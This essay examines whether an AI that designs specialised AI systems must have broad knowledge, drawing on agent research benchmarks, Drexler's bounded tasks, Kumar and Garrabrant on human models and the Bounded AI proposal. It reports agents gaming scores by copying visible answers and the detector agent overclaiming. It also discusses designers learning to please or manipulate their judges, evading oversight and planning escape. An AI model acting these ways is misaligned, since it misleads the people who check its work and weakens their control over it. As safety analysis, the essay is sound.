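Premise 2 holds that a designer must model the deployment environment. The high scores on MLE-bench are good evidence against a sweeping version of this premise. Given a description, a dataset and a metric, agents build competitive models for subjects as different as vaccines and ancient scrolls. The designer need not discover these inputs if people supply them. Results from search programs such as AutoML-Zero suggested the same about the technical steps, and MLE-bench extends this to larger and more realistic tasks.

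The scores don't show that a designer with narrow knowledge could do the same work. Every agent here uses a general language model, trained on text about medicine, commerce and much else. A medal doesn't show how much of this knowledge the agent used. Researchers could test this by training one model only on mathematics, code and AI research and another of similar ability on everything, then giving both the same competitions. If the first did as well, a defender of the proposal could say that closed design tasks don't need a broad designer. None of these benchmarks makes that comparison. The test with rewritten descriptions comes closest, but it removed knowledge only from the instructions, not from the model.

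The scores also don't show that the same agents could handle an open task. Suppose an agent wins a gold medal on a file of card payments. The bank then knows that the agent can fit a detector to that file about as well as the best contestants, but not whether it would have asked for records of closed accounts or noticed that the costs in the metric came from a year when the bank had twice as many staff, since the medal doesn't require either.

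Li and colleagues examined the best solution from each of 252 combinations of model and task, and judged only three to be new approaches. They describe the agents as "engineering optimizers". This lack of originality is a serious shortcoming for someone who wants a machine that invents the next kind of AI, but a good combination of known techniques is usually enough for a bank or a clinic.

The error analyses show that the benchmarks require considerable planning skill, which premise 2 leaves out. Ngo expected a system that combines modules to need both great skill at planning and a broad understanding of the world, but the benchmarks require little of that understanding. An agent that scores well has learned to divide up a long job, spend its time sensibly, check its results and recover from setbacks, all of which would be useful in many jobs besides designing AI. Even if people supplied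 every fact about the bank and kept the designer's subject matter narrow, they would still be relying on a very capable planner.

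## Open-ended AI research and general ability

In almost every machine learning engineering benchmark, someone other than the agent decided what counted as a good result. Researchers often have to decide this for themselves. They choose a question, work out what evidence would answer it, and judge whether to carry on when an experiment fails. An AI given an open-ended task of designing a system for a bank or a clinic would have to do much the same.

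Researchers have disagreed about how much this matters. In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, six participants predicted that an AI able to pass tests of implementing and debugging experiments could automate a significant part of AI research and development (R&D). Two were more sceptical, because they thought the work relied on harder and more open-ended tasks. Agents have since become good enough at the engineering for someone to test this directly.

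### Two unpublished research questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) give an agent the main question of a research paper that is not yet public, then ask the paper's own authors to review what the agent produces. They call this method shadow evaluation. The agent can't find the answer online, and the reviewers have already spent months on the question. The study used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

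One question was about language models' "personas", or stable patterns of behaviour. The agent had to find out whether changing a model's internal numbers could control traits independently of each other, and whether those traits affected behaviour it had not directly trained.

The other question is closer to an AI designer's job. Some models make predictions from tables of data, such as bank or hospital records, and lose accuracy without warning when new data differ from the old. The agent had to design a detector that would raise an alarm when accuracy fell but ignore harmless changes in the data. The detector had to work before anyone knew the right answers for the new data.

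Both agents used Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness. Each had $3,000 to spend on the model, as well as GPU credits, internet access and six days, including a one-day extension. Each could also start helper agents and send its drafts to AI reviewers. The researchers intervened only to fix a fault in the harness, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing.

The agents succeeded at all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, and one agent repaired rented machines that kept crashing. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed their collaborators beforehand on whether an agent would get stuck in errors it could not resolve, and nine of the eleven who answered this question expected that it would.

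### Why the authors rejected the results

On a scale from 1 to 6, where 1 and 2 both mean rejection, David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute gave the personas paper a 2, and Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto gave the detector paper a 1.

In the personas experiment, the agent trained a model on text typical of a trait and then measured the trait mainly by counting words typical of it. A model trained on cheerful text will use more cheerful words, so this measure could make the method look more effective than it was. Africa also saw no principled reason for the five traits the agent had chosen. The agent had planned 42 hours of exploration, but it settled on an approach after five, when the first method it tried gave some positive results.

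The agent with the detector question considered six approaches and rejected them all within fourteen hours. It then wrote a paper arguing that the model's internal workings offered no useful signal. Nguyen agreed from experience that the signals the agent had tried don't work, but he called the general conclusion a "proof by example" fallacy, because a few failures don't show that every attempt will fail. The agent also recommended a simpler detector that used only the model's predictions. This detector's AUC was 0.76 on artificial changes to the data but only 0.60 on real ones, not far above chance, so a bank that saw only the artificial test would have greatly overestimated it.

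The detector agent put its paper through ten rounds of AI review, and each one returned a "weak reject". Kirgis and colleagues found in the logs that both agents responded to such criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than starting again with a new approach. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. The AI reviewers had identified many of the faults that the human experts considered most serious, but listed them among numerous small ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important.

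The researchers repeated the detector experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's harness. This agent had the opposite budget problem: it spent the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly trying out ideas, and had little left to test the best one properly. It did find a real dataset in which conditions had changed, but it made no new contribution either.

Two questions are a very small sample. Two failures rule out only success rates above 78 per cent, by the formula for a clean test record. The collaborators' median forecast was a 30 per cent chance of an acceptable paper, and an agent with that success rate would fail twice in a row about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). The reviews are more informative than this count because they show that neither paper came close to acceptance.

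The design may also have made the agents look worse. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers to the same questions. The agents had to submit a paper and could not report that they had found nothing, which may have encouraged the detector agent's sweeping conclusion. The study's leaders acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. Newer models have come out since, including Claude Opus 5.5, which leads Singularity-Bench.

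In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) used six language-model agents, one for each stage of the scientific process, to try to produce four machine learning papers. Three attempts failed during implementation or evaluation. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) generated 37,802 research ideas with six language models and concluded that AI research agents explore less widely.

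One of three papers submitted to a conference workshop by the AI Scientist-v2 system scored high enough for acceptance. Zochi, another system, had a paper accepted at a major language conference, with some human help in preparing it. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that reviewing is erratic and that developers need not report their rejected papers. If each paper had a 10 per cent chance of acceptance, a developer who submitted 20 would have an 88 per cent chance of at least one acceptance.

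### Whether the missing skill is general

An open-ended question does not necessarily require wide knowledge. The personas question requires a good deal of judgement, but nearly all the relevant facts are about language models. The agents also seem to have known the field well enough, since both reviewers were impressed by their surveys of earlier research and found their first ideas reasonable. The agents were much worse at deciding how much evidence was enough and when to abandon an approach.

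These look like general skills. An auditor who checks three invoices and declares a company's accounts clean makes much the same mistake as the detector agent. Kirgis and colleagues cite a similar weakness in a complex board game, where leading models did not improve across 30 attempts even though they could keep notes on what they learned.

But skill at one long job does not always carry over to another. An agent using the older Claude Opus 4.6 and a similar set-up had built and released an iPhone app on its own. If managing a long project were a single general skill, we might expect the newer agents to have managed their research better. The study's authors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, reasoned badly or became too attached to their early conclusions.

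The personas agent's lack of a score probably also matters. Kirgis and colleagues mention an Anthropic project in which agents looked for ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one, a standard problem in AI safety research, and reportedly got better results than a limited human comparison. Those agents could measure each attempt by the performance of the model it produced, whereas the personas agent had no such measure to show that the traits it had chosen were uninteresting.

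### What the laboratories measure

AI companies report much more automation than these experiments might suggest, though they are measuring something different. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale developed by Epoch AI. At level 0, AI has no part in the work. At level 3, it does large portions of a task under close human direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, it identifies the problem, decides what needs doing, and develops, tests and deploys the solution without human involvement.

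Anthropic reports that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI R&D in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. The company based the figures on internal work records, including Slack messages.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its planned successor is an automated researcher, due by March 2028, that could set its own research questions, according to Fortune (2026).

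In OpenAI's data, agents still needed a lot of help. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with an uncertain outcome. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text the agents produced, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an important decision may take one sentence and the resulting program ten thousand lines. OpenAI also says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

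All these figures come from the companies that sell the models, and such claims can be hard to check. In July, OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks, but Kirgis and colleagues found no mention of this in the 81-page safety report for the release. Still, both companies describe the same limit. Their systems do a growing share of the work, but a person first decides what the work should be.

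The remaining human work limits how much time the automation saves. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the overall speed-up when someone makes a share p of a job s times faster:

Speed-up = 1 ÷ [(1 − p) + p ÷ s]

Suppose a fraud detector takes ten months to develop. People spend four months deciding what the bank needs and judging the results, and six building and training the detector. If building and training become 100 times faster (p = 0.6, s = 100), the overall speed-up is 1 ÷ 0.406, or about 2.5, and the project still takes more than four months. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports a similar limit at Anthropic, where human review became the constraint as Claude produced more code.

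In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an AI as Normal Technology essay about their own study, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI can progress quickly wherever a score is available, for example in making existing systems faster. They doubt that this will lead to explosive progress, but say it is unclear whether the open-ended skills they tested are essential to such progress. The same uncertainty applies to an AI that designs specialised systems, since the share of its work that lacks a score will differ between a sorting method and a sepsis model.

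### The argument from the whole job

In Epoch AI's article on research jobs, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett think an AI that learned to do the open-ended part of AI research would probably be able to do other work too. They argue that a researcher has to operate many kinds of software, coordinate with colleagues and keep complex projects going for a long time, and in many fields also handle equipment. Most of these abilities are useful in other jobs, many of them more routine. They conclude that by the time an AI can replace a researcher entirely, AI will already be able to do most other work.

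Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *How to fully automate software engineering*, apply the argument to a job that needs no laboratory. Writing code is fairly easy to automate because its output can be checked with tests. But an engineer also takes vague requests from customers who don't know exactly what they want, avoids early decisions that will cause trouble later, and coordinates with other teams. To replace engineers completely, an AI would need to handle nearly everything a person can do at a computer. They therefore expect software engineering to be one of the first office jobs AI changes and one of the last it takes over.

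Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success, currently tends to produce models that are good at the practised tasks and much less reliable elsewhere. Erdil and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of practice tasks, and they expect training to produce more general ability as it covers more of what people do at work. Their company, Mechanize, develops training environments of this kind, so it has an interest in the prediction. But their account of current models also gives some support to the other side, since it implies that training can produce narrow skill.

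The argument is strong for a system that takes over a whole job, but the proposal does not require that. People at the bank could keep meeting with customers and lawyers while the AI designer does the rest. Erdil and Barnett are also mainly predicting the order in which AI will take over jobs. Even if office work comes first, someone might later build a system that does only research.

*Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a forum post that replies to Epoch AI, argues that AI R&D may be automated early. AI researchers have very high salaries, so even expensive AI systems would be worth using to replace them. Their work seems to reward intelligence more than most jobs do. Mistakes are tolerable because the best idea matters far more than the number of bad ones. The law rarely requires a person to do the work. AI companies also understand it and have detailed records of it that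 they can use to train a model.

Most of these reasons concern incentives and are weak evidence about whether a model can have research ability without general ability. A company might automate AI research before nursing or law because researchers cost more and regulators don't object, even if the same model had the skills for much of a lawyer's job. Early automation would then not show whether the model was narrow. The records are more relevant, because a company could use them to train a model on AI research in particular. The tolerance for mistakes applies better to a laboratory, which can discard ninety-nine bad ideas, than to an AI designer's clients. A hospital, for example, can't try ninety-nine bad sepsis models on its patients.

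Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, takes a position between the two. According to a summary of *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, he doesn't expect systems "as smart as people in all ways" by 2028, but thinks they can transform research without matching people in every way. His position leaves open which human abilities such a system could lack.

### Do abilities rise together?

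If research skill comes from a general ability, models that are better at one subject should usually be better at others. Psychologists look for this pattern in people with factor analysis, and the same method works for models. In its simplest form, it treats the score of model i on test j as

score(i, j) = average(j) + weight(j) × g(i) + remainder

where g(i) is the model's general ability and the weight shows how strongly the test depends on it. If g explains most of the differences between models, a good score in law predicts a good score in chemistry.

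David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed 591 models and 12 tests and found a strong general factor and a smaller one for knowledge and reading. Burnell and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models and 27 tasks. They found that three factors, for reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling, fitted the results better than one. Both studies used models that are now old, and their tests were mostly short questions with known answers, so they provide little evidence about long research projects.

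A general factor would not show that the abilities depend on one another. Hospitals with large budgets tend to have both better heart surgeons and better eye clinics, but heart surgery doesn't require an eye clinic. Similarly, developers tend to improve a language model in many subjects at once, by making it larger and training it on more text about everything, so the scores would rise together even if each ability could exist alone.

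A deliberate attempt to separate abilities would be better evidence. Kirgis and colleagues mention one. They could not test Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had deliberately limited what it could do in frontier AI R&D. This suggests that a developer can restrict AI research in a general model and leave much of its other ability intact. The proposal requires the reverse, an AI that keeps its skill at designing AI systems but loses most of its other abilities. Anthropic's restriction doesn't show that this is possible, and it may be harder because the skill may depend on those other abilities.

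### Today's designers and what design requires

Today's best AI designers, including the leading agents on the engineering benchmarks, are general models. Even the systems that Kirgis and colleagues list as built for AI research are specialised mostly through their tools, instructions or search procedures. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, is a collection of coding agents that modify their own code, and it keeps those that score well on programming tests. AutoML-Zero was a truly specialised designer, but it relied on a score that people supplied. None of these examples shows a narrowly trained system matching the general models on open-ended work.

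But this does not show that AI design requires generality. Developers have good commercial reasons to build general models whether or not design needs them, since they can sell one model to programmers, lawyers and students. A specialised system for designing AI might be possible but not worth the cost of training.

Experiments could help to separate the two claims. The comparison suggested for the engineering benchmarks, between a model trained only on technical subjects and one trained on everything, would be more revealing on tasks without a score. Researchers would first have to match the two models on closed engineering tasks, so that the narrow one didn't do worse just because it was weaker overall. They could then give both models unpublished research questions and real requests from banks and clinics. If the narrow model did as well as the general one on the research questions but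 worse on the requests, AI research would be separable from general knowledge, but the design of applications would not. If it did as well on both, today's designers would seem to be general for commercial reasons, not because the work requires it.

Researchers could also remove knowledge of subjects such as commerce and human behaviour from a general model, then see whether its designs for a bank got worse. They would need to check that the knowledge was gone, because a model that has only learned to avoid a subject may still use what it knows about it.

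Another experiment would test Erdil and colleagues' view of how general ability arises. Researchers could train a model to judge evidence and abandon bad approaches using only examples from AI research, then test it on an unrelated open-ended job, such as investigating a company's accounts. If it improved there too, developers would struggle to make a better AI designer without also making a more generally capable one. If it improved only at AI research, they could train the judgement that Opus 4.8 lacked without improving the model at other work.

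## Whether a designer with broad knowledge can still have a bounded task

If those experiments showed that a good AI designer has to know about thieves, nurses, banking law and much else, then according to premise 4 the designer would no longer be bounded in the way safety requires. Drexler disagrees because he thinks a system can know about almost anything and still have a limited job. Other writers think that knowledge of people is risky even if the job is limited.

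### Broad knowledge in a translation program

Drexler describes a translation program as a function from text to text (string → string). To match a good human translator, it would need knowledge of sport, technical subjects, cultural references and people's motives. Google's neural translation system showed signs of this breadth. One version handled 12 language pairs with no more parameters than a single-pair version, and it did nearly as well as the best single-pair models. Sentences with the same meaning also produced similar patterns of numbers inside the model, whatever their language. The model therefore seemed to represent meaning, but its only task was to translate the next sentence.

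A translation system is safer than a chatbot that explains how to make a poison, although both are functions from text to text, because the original largely determines what a correct translation can contain. Someone who reads both languages can therefore spot an addition. A request for a fraud detector determines much less about the resulting program. Thousands of different programs might satisfy the bank, and the designer chooses among them.

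*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) separates three properties of agents: intelligence (the ability to acquire and use knowledge), affordances (ways of acting in the world) and goal-directedness. The paper proposes a "Scientist AI" that would be very intelligent but have no goals of its own. Its affordances would be minimal, because its only permitted output would be its best estimate of a probability.

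Such a system could estimate how likely a given detector is to catch 70 per cent of next month's fraud, but it could not choose a detector for the bank. Developers could combine it with a simple search program that proposes detectors at random. The estimates might then replace some of the month-long trials that make search slow. But the search would favour any detector that the Scientist AI overrated, so the bank would still have to test the detector it selected.

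### Why a limited goal gives little reason to seek power

Much of the worry about capable AI comes from Bostrom's idea of instrumental convergence, which is that agents with very different final goals may have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as surviving, becoming more intelligent and acquiring resources. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarked to Drexler around 1990 that even a narrow goal could have this result, since a machine whose goal was to play the best possible game of chess might convert everything it could reach into chess-playing machinery.

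Drexler answers with another of Bostrom's ideas, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any goal. If so, a superintelligent system can have the goal of translating one sentence, and it would gain nothing from surviving once it had finished.

A small calculation shows why the length of the job matters. Suppose an AI designer could spend 100 hours obtaining more computing power, which would then save it one hour on every job:

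- If it cares only about the present job, it loses 100 − 1 = 99 hours.
- If it cares about its next 10,000 jobs, it gains 10,000 − 100 = 9,900 hours.

A designer whose objective is "finish this detector" therefore has no reason to acquire the computers, but one that wants to serve all future clients as well as possible does. Minsky's problem arises with the objective "build the best possible detector", because more computing power might always improve the detector slightly.

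Drexler's bounded tasks avoid this with limits on time and scope and with a price on resources and side effects. In symbols, the designer would maximise

success at the task − λ × resources used − μ × unintended effects

where λ and μ set how heavily each cost counts. Resources are easy to measure. Unintended effects are harder, because somebody has to decide which ones matter to people. A traveller stranded by a refused payment matters, for instance, while a slightly longer log file does not.

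A bank also wants its detector monitored for years, and Ngo expected such work to require a system with very long-term plans. Drexler would instead divide it into short tasks, such as consulting the users, checking the service and installing an upgrade. He accepts that the services as a whole would still tend to preserve themselves and gain resources, because people keep useful software and give it more computers. He calls this a tropism, like a plant's tendency to grow towards light, and compares it with the behaviour of an economy. No single system would have to plan it, but people might find the services difficult to switch off if thousands of banks and clinics depended on them.

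Drexler's argument shows that a limited objective gives a system little reason to seek power, but not that developers can reliably give a system the objective they have in mind. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, some agents with short, well-defined jobs still raised their scores by copying visible answers, which was useless to the client.

### Whether cost removes unused abilities

Drexler's other argument is that penalising computation removes abilities a task does not use, so optimised components would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". This doesn't require λ to match the real price of computing. Developers could set it artificially high to leave a system no room for irrelevant planning.

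He wrote in 2019 that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path. People now translate with general language models that can also plan a route, partly because a company can spread the cost of one general model over many uses. Michaud and colleagues observe that the most competent AI systems in any field are general ones. They also suggest a technical reason. If a network can learn some skills only after simpler ones, developers may have to train it on broad data to obtain a narrow skill.

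Developers could remove the surplus abilities afterwards. In tests with handwritten digits and language models, Michaud and colleagues tentatively found that methods based on pruning, or deleting parts of a trained network, produced better small, narrow systems than training from scratch or distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a large one. But when several skills share the same parts of a network, pruning can't precisely separate the wanted skills from the unwanted ones. Cost alone therefore seems unlikely to make an AI designer narrow, so developers would have to rely more on its objective and on what they let it do.

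Drexler leaves open how many tasks are as safe as translation, but he expects them to range from driving cars to engineering a city's transport system, for which broad knowledge would be "(in itself) non-threatening".

### The case against models of people

Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) also use transport as their main example in *Thoughts on Human Models*, but they reach a more worried conclusion. They imagine asking an advanced AI to design mass transit for a new city. Its operators first try it on invented cities, including some strange ones, and the designs look sensible and come with good supporting arguments. The operators must then decide whether to build the design for the real city.

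Kumar and Garrabrant would trust the result more if the AI had no model of people's preferences, thinking or behaviour. Such an AI could produce a design that looks good mainly by producing a good design. An AI that models its judges can also produce a bad design that appeals to them. With invented figures, suppose that 30 per cent of its designs are good and that all the good ones look good. If 10 per cent of the bad ones also look good, then

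P(good | looks good) = 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.10) ≈ 81%

If the AI's knowledge of its judges raises that 10 per cent to 60, the result is

P(good | looks good) = 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.60) ≈ 42%

The judges' approval is much weaker evidence in the second case, even though they are just as careful. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this with a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject. They admit that avoiding human models does not remove the problem entirely. If operators keep rejecting bad designs and adjusting the AI, they may select for designs that fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker because it acts less often.

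Their other concerns depend on mistakes or on very detailed models. A programming error that reverses an AI's objective will make a puzzle-solving AI avoid solving puzzles, but it could make an AI that tries to satisfy human preferences seek what people most want to avoid. Knowledge of people also makes it easier for a faulty system to hide its activities or manipulate its operators. A sufficiently detailed model of a person might have experiences of its own, so running it could cause suffering, which Bostrom calls "mind crime".

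The concern about independent checking matters most for an AI designer, because the problem can arise without a bug or a wish to deceive. A bank's managers see a detector's test results and the designer's explanation of them. If developers trained the designer to produce work that managers approve of, it may learn which explanations reassure managers as well as which detectors work.

This conflicts directly with one of Drexler's proposals. He wants to use models of human approval to warn about dangerous plans and constrain other systems, whereas Kumar and Garrabrant use such a model as a typical example of what worries them. Keeping the approval model separate from the designer might satisfy both, because the model could then check finished designs without giving the designer a target to train against. Drexler notes that such a model could evaluate only consequences that have already been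 predicted, so it would not account for a detector driving away customers unless another system had predicted this.

The disagreement is narrower than it first appears. Drexler accepts that some human-like abilities are riskier than skill at proving theorems, because they can support political manipulation or capture people's attention. His example is XiaoIce, a chatbot trained partly to keep conversations going as long as possible. Kumar and Garrabrant don't regard their arguments as decisive, and they acknowledge that an AI without models of humans may be hard to use well, because people would have to turn every vague wish into an exact task without its help.

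### The behaviorist genie

An older proposal would permit some models of people but limit their detail. Bostrom calls a task-directed AI a genie. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes one of Yudkowsky's ideas, a genie whose developers have kept it from modelling minds in more detail than a permitted class of models allows. The word "behaviorist" refers to the psychologists who studied what people do and avoided theories of their inner thoughts. For example, the genie might know that 2 per cent of customers leave a bank after a refused payment, but have no model of how a particular customer feels about it.

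The idea is meant to reduce the risks of mind crime, manipulation of the programmers and uncontrolled self-improvement. It would also stop the AI from reasoning about distant superintelligences that might try to influence it. The genie could still be extremely good at working with physical objects and technology. Its developers would have to solve most of the other problems of making a task-directed AI safe, but the restriction might make those problems considerably easier.

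Arbital describes the drawbacks as severe. An AI with little understanding of people can't do much to help its makers work out what people value, even for a single command. The makers also need a reliable way to tell whenever it is trying to model a person or anything people have partly caused, which includes nearly everything in a bank's records. If the AI proposed a new subject every second and people had to approve each one, checking the day's 86,400 proposals at a minute each would take 180 people working eight-hour shifts.

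The restriction could block some of the knowledge an AI designer needs. It applies to AI minds and to the genie's understanding of itself, partly to make self-improvement harder. A scan reader is probably too simple to count as a mind, but understanding how neural networks learn is useful for building both scan readers and a more capable designer.

In a comment on the Arbital entry, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave two reasons for not spending time on the idea yet. First, he would be shocked if people gave up so much usefulness for safety. That would require extraordinary coordination and the failure of every reasonable alternative for controlling AI. Second, he doubted that the restriction makes control much easier. If an AI is under control only until it starts thinking about people, he wrote, that is a "super scary bug" which will probably cause trouble some other way.

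His point about usefulness is convincing for general products, though products for a narrow market such as chip layout might lose little. His point about bugs is persuasive if the worry is that an AI wants to manipulate its operators, because keeping it ignorant would not fix that fault. It is less persuasive against Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about checking, since a designer can learn to please its judges simply because its developers rewarded it for doing so.

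### What a designer without models of people could build

The most direct way to apply these ideas is to choose the training material. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes "STEM AI", which developers would train only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would also inspect its internal workings to check that it wasn't reasoning about anything else.

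A designer of this kind could probably build a protein structure predictor, because it would not need to know why anyone wants the answers. Even data on protein shapes contain slight traces of people, since scientists choose which proteins to measure. Kumar and Garrabrant make a similar point about puzzles, which contain information about whoever set them. However, the traces in protein data are unlikely to help a designer manipulate a biologist.

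A tutor is much harder to design. If a pupil writes that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5, she has probably added the tops and the bottoms separately. A good tutor identifies that mistake and explains why the method fails. A designer without models of people could train a tutor on records of pupils' answers and let it learn such mistakes from the data. The tutor would then contain a model of pupils that the designer lacked. But teachers, rather than the designer, would have to judge whether the tutor's explanations made sense to a ten-year-old, and whether pupils scored well because the tutor kept giving them hints.

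A fraud detector is an intermediate case. A behaviorist genie might use simple customer statistics to choose a threshold, and it could learn old kinds of fraud from past payments. But it could hardly anticipate the thieves' next method, which depends on what they know, what they want and how they expect the bank to respond.

### Limiting abilities instead of knowledge

Bounded AI, a 2025 proposal from the research group Convergence Analysis, treats each ability as a dimension in a large space and each AI system as a point in that space. Some combinations of abilities are enough to deliver much of the benefit that people expect from superintelligence, and some are enough to cause a catastrophe. The goal is a "Goldilocks Zone" of systems that are useful enough without being dangerous. Such systems would be very strong in some abilities and weak in others, so one might be excellent at chemistry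 but poor at persuasion and at planning its own escape.

Convergence Analysis wants developers to show that a system's effects are limited and that people can interrupt them, both inside and outside its field of use. People must be better able to interrupt the system when its possible effects are larger or less certain. Developers must also assess the whole system, since tools and supervision can add to or reduce what a model can do alone.

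It is an open question whether systems can stay in the zone, and the proposal calls it a conjecture that they can. AlphaFold is a good example in favour of the conjecture. Convergence Analysis noted in early 2025 that OpenAI's o1 reasoned better than GPT-4o but was worse at some language tasks. This shows that one ability can improve while another gets slightly worse, but a small loss in language ability is far from the inability to manipulate people that safety might require.

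The proposal excludes fields where the potential harm is large and people's understanding is poor. Convergence Analysis gives automating AI alignment research as an example, though it would allow an AI to do the parts that people could reliably oversee or verify. It also warns about fields such as medical research and psychotherapy, where the abilities that bring great benefits are hard to separate from those that can do unacceptable damage.

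An AI designer that accepts any request seems to belong in that high-risk group. It could use the same skill to build a detector of dangerous molecules or a program that invents them. Its products are also meant for use outside the laboratory, whereas Bounded AI requires a barrier between the system's field and the rest of the world. A designer of chip layouts fits the proposal much better.

### Premise 4 in each sense of "bounded"

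These proposals set different limits, so evidence in favour of one may not support another.

| Proposal | What it limits | What it leaves broad |
|---|---|---|
| Drexler's translation program | Objective | Subject matter |
| Scientist AI | Objective and direct effects | Subject matter |
| Behaviorist genie | Objective, and knowledge of minds | Knowledge of the physical world |
| AI without human models, in Kumar and Garrabrant | Knowledge of people | Other subjects |
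| Bounded AI | Effects, mainly by limiting abilities | Abilities that are safe in its field |

If "bounded" refers to subject matter, premise 4 is too broad. None of these writers gives a reason to fear an AI designer's knowledge of tyres or proteins in itself. But Kumar and Garrabrant give a good reason to be wary of its detailed knowledge of people, which makes its work harder to check and its faults more harmful. A premise limited to knowledge of people is still a serious problem for the proposal, because banks, hospitals and schools want systems that have to suit people.

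If "bounded" refers to the objective, premise 4 is false. A designer may know all about banking and still only have to build one detector by Friday on a fixed budget. Its knowledge gives it more ways to satisfy a badly chosen objective, but doesn't make the objective open-ended.

If "bounded" refers to effects, the designer's knowledge does not determine whether its task is bounded. A designer that had seen only payment records could still cause millions of refused payments if a thousand banks installed its detector. Even a designer that knew about everything would change nothing if nobody used its work. An AI designer's effects may well be unbounded, but this depends largely on what its systems do once people install them.

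## Limiting the kinds of system built and dividing the design work

According to premise 3, people want specialised systems for environments with no common limit on subject matter. But whoever runs an AI designer can choose which requests reach it. They could refuse everything outside a few technical fields, or they could accept any request but divide each job among people and narrow services, so that no single person or service has to understand all of it.

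### A list of permitted fields

A permitted list removes tasks until everything the designer must know falls within a field that people can name in advance. If the designer works only on chip layouts, for example, that field is electronics, and the argument's first conclusion no longer follows.

| Field | What the designer must know | Where people come in |
|---|---|---|
| Faster algorithms | Mathematics and computers | When someone uses the program |
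| Chip layout | Circuits and manufacturing rules | When a company decides which chip to make |
| Protein structure prediction | Physics, chemistry and measured shapes | When someone uses a shape to develop a medicine or a poison |
| Drug design | Chemistry, biology and what patients will put up with | In the choice of the drug itself |

The first three fields suit a list well, but a designer limited to such a list can't build fraud detectors, sepsis models or tutors. Epoch AI expects most of AI's value to come from automating ordinary work of this kind. People would still build those systems as they do now, perhaps more cheaply, because the designer could give them faster chips and training algorithms. But it would not be the machine the proposal's supporters wanted, which could supply whatever an economy needs.

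Somebody also has to decide which requests belong on the list. A client who asks for a program that finds molecules to block a certain nerve enzyme may want a medicine or a poison. A designer that knows only chemistry can't tell which, so people or another system must check the client's purpose. Drexler suggests one check: watching which other services a system uses. A system that organises food production would normally use services for preparing and delivering food, so a warning could be triggered if it started using services for making neurotoxins.

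Drug design shows how a technical field can still involve people's preferences. Suppose, with invented figures, that a drug-design tool has found three candidates for treating a cancer:

| Drug | Patients whose tumour shrinks | Patients left with numb hands |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 20% |
| B | 50% | 5% |
| C | 45% | 10% |

Let w be how bad numb hands are, on a scale where 1 cancels out the whole benefit of a smaller tumour. Drug A is better than B if

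0.60 − 0.20w > 0.50 − 0.05w

which is true when w is less than about 0.67. A retired teacher might choose A and a pianist B. If the tool is to recommend one drug, its designer has to put a value on w, and chemistry can't supply it.

The tool could leave the choice to doctors and patients. Drexler proposes that advisory systems offer several options with their costs, benefits and risks, and drop an option only if another is at least as good in every respect and better in some. Here the tool would drop C, which is worse than B on both counts, and present A and B. He also wants developers to judge advice by what would happen if the client followed it, so that the system isn't rewarded for being persuasive.

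This takes w out of the designer's job, but somebody still has to decide which effects to measure. If C were the only drug that left patients' sense of taste intact and nobody had thought to record taste, the tool would discard C even though some patients would have preferred it. The people who make the list could ask patients once which effects matter to them and apply the answer to many cancer drugs. With that help, drug design could probably go on the list, but it would need more human work than chip layout.

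### Modules that hide decisions

Dividing the design work keeps the range of requests wide. Software engineers have long divided large programs into modules so that different people can work on them separately. *On the Criteria to Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1971) showed that the choice of boundaries between modules matters as much as the number of modules.

Parnas's example is a program that makes an index. It takes a line such as "red brick house", repeatedly moves the first word to the end to get "brick house red" and "house red brick", and prints every version of every line in alphabetical order. Most programmers would divide it by steps, with one module to read the lines, one to shift the words, one to sort and one to print. All of these modules then depend on how the computer stores the lines. Parnas instead had each module hide a design decision from the others,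 which engineers call information hiding. One module stores the lines, and the others can get, say, the third letter of the second word from it without depending on how it finds that letter.

The two programs might be identical when they run. The difference appears when somebody changes a decision:

| Change | Modules to alter if divided by steps | Modules to alter if divided by decisions |
|---|---|---|
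| Format of the incoming text | 1 | 1 |
| Whether to keep every line in memory | All | 1 |
| How to pack letters into memory | All | 1 |
| Whether to store the shifted lines or just an index to them | 3 | 1 |
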